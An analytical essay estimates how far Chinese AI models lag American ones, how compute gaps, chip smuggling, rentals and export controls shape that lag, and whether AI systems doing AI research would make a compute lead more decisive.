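IFP's analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index puts the best Chinese models about 6.5 months behind the best American ones. At the index's recent rate of growth, that lag equals seven or eight points. In May 2025, Recorded Future (2025) had estimated a lag of three to six months.

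Other measurements compare different groups of models. Epoch AI's May 2026 measurement of a four-month lag covers open-weight models from any country. Many of the best are Chinese, but some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, and some American developers release open ones. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. The measured lag also depends on when models are released, so two careful measurements a few weeks apart could easily differ by a month.

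Ratings by ordinary users make the gap look smallest. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. By the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Heffernan's figure of 2.7% for the gap means little because the scale has an arbitrary zero. Many of the questions users ask are probably too easy to show a difference between the best models. The American and British governments jointly assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, and found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

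Most of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, for which Chinese developers have generally had less compute to spare. The lag between the best models each country has built may therefore be longer than 6.5 months.

### The lag that a compute gap should produce

A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute trails by about 11 months if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The same calculation would convert each estimate of the American advantage into an expected lag if compute were the only difference between the two countries.

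| American advantage | What it measures | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | Chips in each country | 9 months |
| 10 times | Spending on data centres in 2025 | 11 months |
| 16 times | Compute for training | 13 months |

IFP also calculates that, without distillation, a 16-fold advantage would give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The lead would be this short because American developers' effective compute has grown 16-fold in a little over a year.

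A lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a 3.8-fold advantage in effective compute (12^(6.5/12)). Chinese developers must therefore have made up a factor of about two if the true gap in compute is sevenfold, or about four if it is sixteenfold.

Diminishing returns to compute can't by themselves shorten the lag. They make the difference in scores smaller, but the follower still needs just as long to reach the leader's present amount of effective compute. Something must be raising the capability that Chinese developers get from each chip, or the estimates of their compute must be too low.

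### How Chinese developers make up the difference

Distillation could account for the whole factor, since it probably reduces the compute needed for broad capability severalfold. IFP says distillation removes about half of the expected 13-month lag. That is exactly the difference between the expected and measured lags, so if IFP got its figure by subtraction, the figure also includes the effect of everything else Chinese developers did well.

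Chinese developers have found good methods of their own. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which lets a model process long texts with less computation and memory, and a design from Moonshot that handles up to a million tokens. Z.ai and other Chinese developers adopted DeepSeek's method. American developers can copy these methods, so the methods help China catch up only where the Americans are slower to use them or need them less.

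Chinese developers share methods, which is the closest they have come to a pooled national effort. There is much less evidence that they pool chips. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state project to expand national computing capacity, but a year after it began, China had 633 large data centres rather than one enormous cluster. If pooled chips explained the short lag, some Chinese site should be close to Colossus 2 in size, but Horinger is far smaller.

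Smuggled and rented chips are a better explanation, at least if we start from official sales. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Trade records support the idea of large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz notes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

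ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, suggests that four Chinese developers made six of their leading models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can get only by renting or smuggling them.

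Events since 2022 count more strongly against the view that compute decides who leads. Rhodium Group finds that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the ratio of American to Chinese data-centre spending doubled. According to the formula, that doubling should have added about three months to China's lag.

At least two things limit what can be concluded from this. Much of the American spending of 2025 paid for chips that would train models in 2026 or later. Reasoning models also gave Chinese developers a large improvement for little compute at an opportune time. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026, which would explain why the lag had stayed fairly constant. But Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has suggested that the gap in capability may be "actually widening".

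### What the export controls restrict

The American export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a country's developers lose access to compute. They are a poor experiment, because the rules have changed repeatedly, many chips got through, and no one can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

American export controls have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. In December 2024, the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data. Since January 2026, it has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The exporter must show that American customers won't face shortages, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States.

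Few chips seem to have reached China under licence. Nvidia had apparently sold no H200s there by the spring of 2026. The Commerce Department returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia without acting on them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold none of its weaker H20 chips in China during one quarter of 2025.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent advanced chips abroad legally, even when Nvidia couldn't sell them the same chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Providers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get licences.

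The rule has two obvious gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance could say its chips were only ranking videos, and American officials would have to check whether that was true.

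ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, the rule will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month for every ten percentage points of Chinese rented compute it stops. To cause the six-month delay in the article's title, the rule would have to stop about half of the rented compute. By the formula, a six-month delay in compute would add less than two months to China's lag in capability if Chinese compute grows as fast as IFP expected. IFP expected it to nearly double in a year, to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and at that rate a six-month delay would leave China with 72% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

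### How far Chinese chips have come

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, largely because Nvidia's official exports stopped. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped more than twice as much computing power in Google TPUs in the third quarter alone as Huawei is expected to produce in all of 2026.

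Memory is the main bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which limits the tasks they do well, and most of the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

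Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors:

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

China's memory makers should catch up quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels most of that gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could give it in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

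Hart reports that China's government aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030. If this counts 16-bit operations, that equals about 10 million H100s. The planned investment is $532 billion over five years, less than Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to spend in 2026 alone.

Electricity won't hold China back. Rhodium Group calculates that China could power 280 GW of data centres by 2030, more than twice what the United States could. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so that power would support as much computing as roughly 110 GW of Nvidia's hardware, which is still far more than China will have chips for.

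Huawei's chips are also hard to use for training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

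### Do the controls widen the gap?

Chinese developers behave as if the controls hurt them. They have repeatedly said that a shortage of compute is a core limit on their ability to compete with American developers, and they still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, one Chinese AI leader says his peers are experts at getting the most out of a few GPUs but lack the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next paradigm.

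Supporters say the controls work when officials enforce them. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close through loopholes and distillation, and that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei has since given another reason to want a large lead. In a passage that Qian quotes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

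A 24-month lead would take much more than closing loopholes. If effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year, a lead that long requires a 144-fold (12²) advantage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in total compute from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. That corresponds to a 12-month lead, and only if Chinese developers also lost the benefit of distillation. To reach 24 months, American developers would also have to get far ahead in methods, or progress at the frontier would have to slow so that the same compute gap took longer to close.

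Critics reply that the controls push China to supply itself. China's five largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment have recently grown by 36% a year, while the five leading foreign companies' sales there have shrunk by 3% a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an interest in selling to China, argues that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips.

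The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese customers want more AI chips than Huawei can make, so Nvidia's chips would mostly add to Huawei's instead of replacing them. It also predicted in 2025 that Beijing would protect Huawei's market whatever the United States did, and Beijing's later restrictions on the H200 support that prediction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

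This seems right for the next few years. The critics have a stronger case on software, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips will find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could make the software competitive, although it is still years behind Nvidia's. The controls may therefore widen the gap this decade but help China narrow it in the next.

### What the record would show by 2028

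The controls will soon be a better test than they have been so far, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out just as the United States restricts chip rentals. Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much depends on enforcement and Chinese production. The last column applies the twelvefold formula to Rhodium's estimates for 2030.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2027 | US advantage in 2030 | Expected lag in 2030 |
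|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | Strong growth | 7 times | 3 times | 5 months |
| Looser controls | Weak growth | 7 times | 5 times | 8 months |
| Strict controls | Strong growth | 12 times | 5 times | 8 months |
| Strict controls | Weak growth | 12 times | 17 times | 14 months |

Rhodium Group expects a policy between the two. If the United States enforces the controls strictly and compute determines who leads, the doubled compute advantage should lengthen China's lag by about three months, from 6.5 months to nine or ten by 2028. Chinese developers should also release fewer large models and have more trouble serving them to customers. If the lag is still about six months after a year or two of a twelvefold compute gap, then compute matters much less than Anthropic thinks.

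Three months of progress is only about four points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the scores of individual leading models are uncertain by about three points either way. One impressive Chinese release is therefore too little evidence to draw conclusions from, though many people did so with DeepSeek-R1. An average over a year of releases would be much more reliable.

It will also be hard to separate the effects of fewer chips and less distillation, because American developers are tightening their safeguards against distillation at the same time. Small developers outside China could serve as a comparison, since the safeguards affect them too but the chip controls mostly don't. If only the Chinese developers fell further behind, the loss of chips would be the more likely reason.

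The United States gains most from its compute if AGI comes soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI progress takes off only in the 2030s. By then China may be able to make enough chips to use its electricity. If so, the American advantage in 2026 would not reliably predict who reaches AGI first.

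## Will compute matter more once AI systems do AI research?

China's chance of catching up in the 2030s depends on AI improving gradually until then. Progress could speed up well before then if AI systems take over AI research. A developer would then need chips to run the AI systems doing the research as well as their experiments, which could make a lead in compute more valuable than it is now. But those systems might also find methods that require fewer chips.

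### Compute that buys researchers

Developers compete for a small number of talented people, and money can't quickly create more of them. It could create more AI researchers, since a developer with spare chips would only have to run another copy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI that matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. (Two of the co-authors, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to build such systems.)

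Once AI systems do AI research, a lead could compound, because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Amodei's prediction that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula that can show how much compounding to expect:

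research speed = *φ*(*F*) × (research compute)^½

*F* is the capability of the model that does the research, and *φ*(*F*) is how productive that model is. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Gan's scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scenario takes 18 months, based on the AI Futures Project's judgment. Compute doubles every six months, and the final model does research ten times as fast as the first on the same chips.

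Gan models one developer, but the formula also works for two. The table assumes that a leader and a rival start at the same level and put the same share of their compute into research.

| Leader's advantage in compute | Leader's advantage in research speed at the start | How far the rival has got when the leader finishes | How much later the rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 58% of the way | 2.3 months |
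| 3 times | 1.7 times | 32% | 6.7 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 15% | 15 months |

The delays aren't much longer than the 2, 5 and 11 months that the same advantages would give at the recent pace of progress. But the gap in capability is far larger than it would be at that pace, because the leader makes most of its progress in its last few months. A rival with two thirds of the leader's compute has made only a little over half of that progress when the leader finishes, though it needs just ten more weeks to catch up to that point. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do in those ten weeks that the rival can't later undo.

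### Can better methods replace chips?

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has already discovered improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. If AI systems find many larger compute savings, a developer with few chips but excellent methods might overtake one with many chips. But the systems would usually need chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu describe this with a production function, an equation for how much research effort *F* a developer gets from its experiment compute *K* and its research labour *L*. (*F* no longer stands for capability here.) *L* includes human researchers and copies of AI ones. With equal weights on compute and labour, the equation is

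*F* = (½*K*^*s* + ½*L*^*s*)^(1/*s*), where *s* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace experiments. Suppose a developer starts with *K* = 1 and *L* = 1, then gets ten times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments.

If *σ* = 2, substitution is easy. For example, clever researchers can answer a question with a small experiment instead of a large one. Then *s* = ½, and research effort rises to (½ + ½√10)² = 4.3.

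If *σ* = ½, substitution is hard, perhaps because a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one. Then *s* = −1, and research effort rises only to 1/(½ + ½/10) = 1.8. Research effort can never exceed 2, however many researchers the developer adds, because they will be waiting for experiments.

| Increase in research labour | Research effort if substitution is easy (*σ* = 2) | Research effort if substitution is hard (*σ* = ½) |
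|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 1.998 |

A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments, which makes its research effort ten times as high whatever the value of *σ*. A lead in compute is therefore valuable in both cases, but *σ* determines whether better methods can outweigh it.

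Suppose one developer has three times its rival's chips, so that *K* = 3, *L* = 3 and *F* = 3. The rival has *K* = 1, but its models are so efficient that it can run ten AI researchers on the chips the first developer needs for one, which gives it *L* = 10. The rival's research effort is then 4.3 if substitution is easy, which puts it ahead of the first developer, but only 1.8 if substitution is hard, which puts it behind.

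Compute predicts the leader best when research effort can't easily replace it. That is also when AI systems that do research speed up progress least. People who expect AI research to take off without new hardware are assuming that ideas can largely replace experiments, so they should be less confident that the developer with the most chips will win.

### When progress would feed itself

Whitfill and Wu also work out when AI researchers could keep accelerating progress without any new chips. In their model, the efficiency of methods, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to

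*A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

The constant *φ* measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder, and *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. As *A* rises, the same chips can run more AI researchers. If *σ* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, but if *σ* is below 1, *φ* alone has to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high *φ* implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the same acceleration without AI.

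When *σ* is above 1, the condition reduces to *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*). Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else held research back, full automation would speed up progress tenfold within about a year and a half.

Even if AI systems do AI research, training time could limit how fast it progresses, because training a leading model can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are. Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, which means that doing one task much faster can't make up for neglecting another. Under that assumption, cheaper AI researchers help less than AI researchers that can take over tasks only people could do before.

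New methods may also need more chips before they are useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on pre-training in which methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. It also gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

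### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from 27 annual observations of staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. In their model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a developer to use *σ*% more compute per researcher. The companies increased their compute so much that the estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which means that substitution is easy.

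They then counted experiments instead of operations. As AI models grow, an experiment close to the size of a leading model needs more compute, and the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. Yet companies have devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if researchers couldn't substitute for it. The new estimate was *σ* = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

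Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Because the second version controls for training compute, this assumption leaves only headcount to vary, so the −0.10 depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices. Epoch AI has since found that most of OpenAI's "training" budget that year went on experiments, so the assumed ratio was probably far too low.

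A better test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, suggest this but admit it would be expensive. They also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. However, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 46% if substituting researchers for compute is easy and by 33% if it is hard, and few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. It would be better to ask about ten times as many researchers, because the difference would be larger.

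### What changed inside the companies in 2026

Developers have begun using compute to do researchers' work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less.

In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research and development Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. It is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same pace as before, research would be only about a third faster.

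Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

return to research × *ε* × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data, in which ten times the compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (6.5 × ln 10). The proportional gain in research productivity when the best model improves by one point, *ε*, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

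To estimate *ε*, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its effect on productivity was roughly zero, so *ε* is (ln 4)/16, or 9% per point. Since staff probably overestimated the benefit, they concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

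That conclusion depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But technical workers in METR's survey thought AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a doubling gives only 4% per point, which is below the threshold on either assumption.

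In a September system card, a safety report on one of its models, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of AI development. METR studied the question between 12 August and 29 October, with access to Anthropic's unreleased results, compute data and staff. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

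Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's model development has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes values below and above two, so METR's finding is compatible with the system card's. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and says growth in compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant.

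METR's analysis is the best evidence so far because an outside group produced it, but other outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

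A speed-up of 1.9 times can't settle the dispute about substitution. In the equal-weights example, that speed-up takes about three times as much research labour if substitution is easy and 19 times as much if it is hard. In the hard case, almost no further speed-up would be possible without more compute for experiments. If Anthropic's pace kept doubling while its experiment compute grew at the usual rate, that would be strong evidence that substitution is easy.

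### Research compute and how quickly it can grow

If AI does the research, research compute, including the chips that run a developer's AI researchers, is the best measure of compute for predicting the leader. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost 1.5 times as much total compute as Anthropic but perhaps only 10% more for research. In Gan's scenario, a 10% advantage puts the leader about two weeks ahead at the finish, and a rival could cancel that lead by starting seven weeks earlier. Outsiders can't measure research compute to within 10%, so they couldn't have used it to predict which of the two would win.

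Total compute still matters because a developer can move chips into research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". If Anthropic stopped serving customers, it would have at most 37% more compute for everything else, which would make its research about 17% faster by the square-root rule. Google could gain more, since DeepMind uses less than half of Google's compute. Doubling DeepMind's research compute would make its research about 40% faster.

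Moving chips from customers to research is expensive. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Dylan Patel* (2026) that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from compute that costs $10–15 million. The interview's summary nevertheless describes the leading developers as shifting compute from inference to research as AI comes closer to improving itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a reason to give up some revenue for research.

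Outsiders know very little about how developers divide their research compute. To estimate whether experiments or researchers are in shorter supply, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know how much developers spend on running AI researchers, but they found no public data on this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They want developers to track it in a standard way, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be much less reliable.

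### Keeping the best model in-house

Developers already use their best models internally before releasing them. A developer could delay release for longer so that its strongest model speeds up only its own research. Gan's formula gives a rough idea of how much that would help. In the middle column below, the rival can use the leader's best model for research as soon as it exists. In the last column, each developer can use only its own models.

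| Leader's advantage in compute | Rival's delay if it can use the leader's best model | Rival's delay if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 3 times | 2 months | 6.7 months |
| 10 times | 5 months | 15 months |

Keeping the model in-house roughly triples the leader's advantage in this scenario. The effect on research speed is probably smaller than the table shows, because a company is unlikely to let a competitor use its newest model without limits. But the table leaves out distillation, which a leader could also prevent by not selling access. Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, so they might lose more than the table shows.

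A leading company could keep its newest model private for a few months and earn revenue by selling its previous one. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, though for security reasons. This works as long as the older model is still better than what rivals sell. Once a rival releases a stronger model, the company will lose customers and revenue unless it releases its newest one.

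A government could also limit the advantage. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that would require developers to do their AI research with models at least nine months old. This would stop a leader from using its newest model to build the next one. The regulator would have to see which model each company's researchers were using. It would also have to worry about foreign rivals, since the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead.
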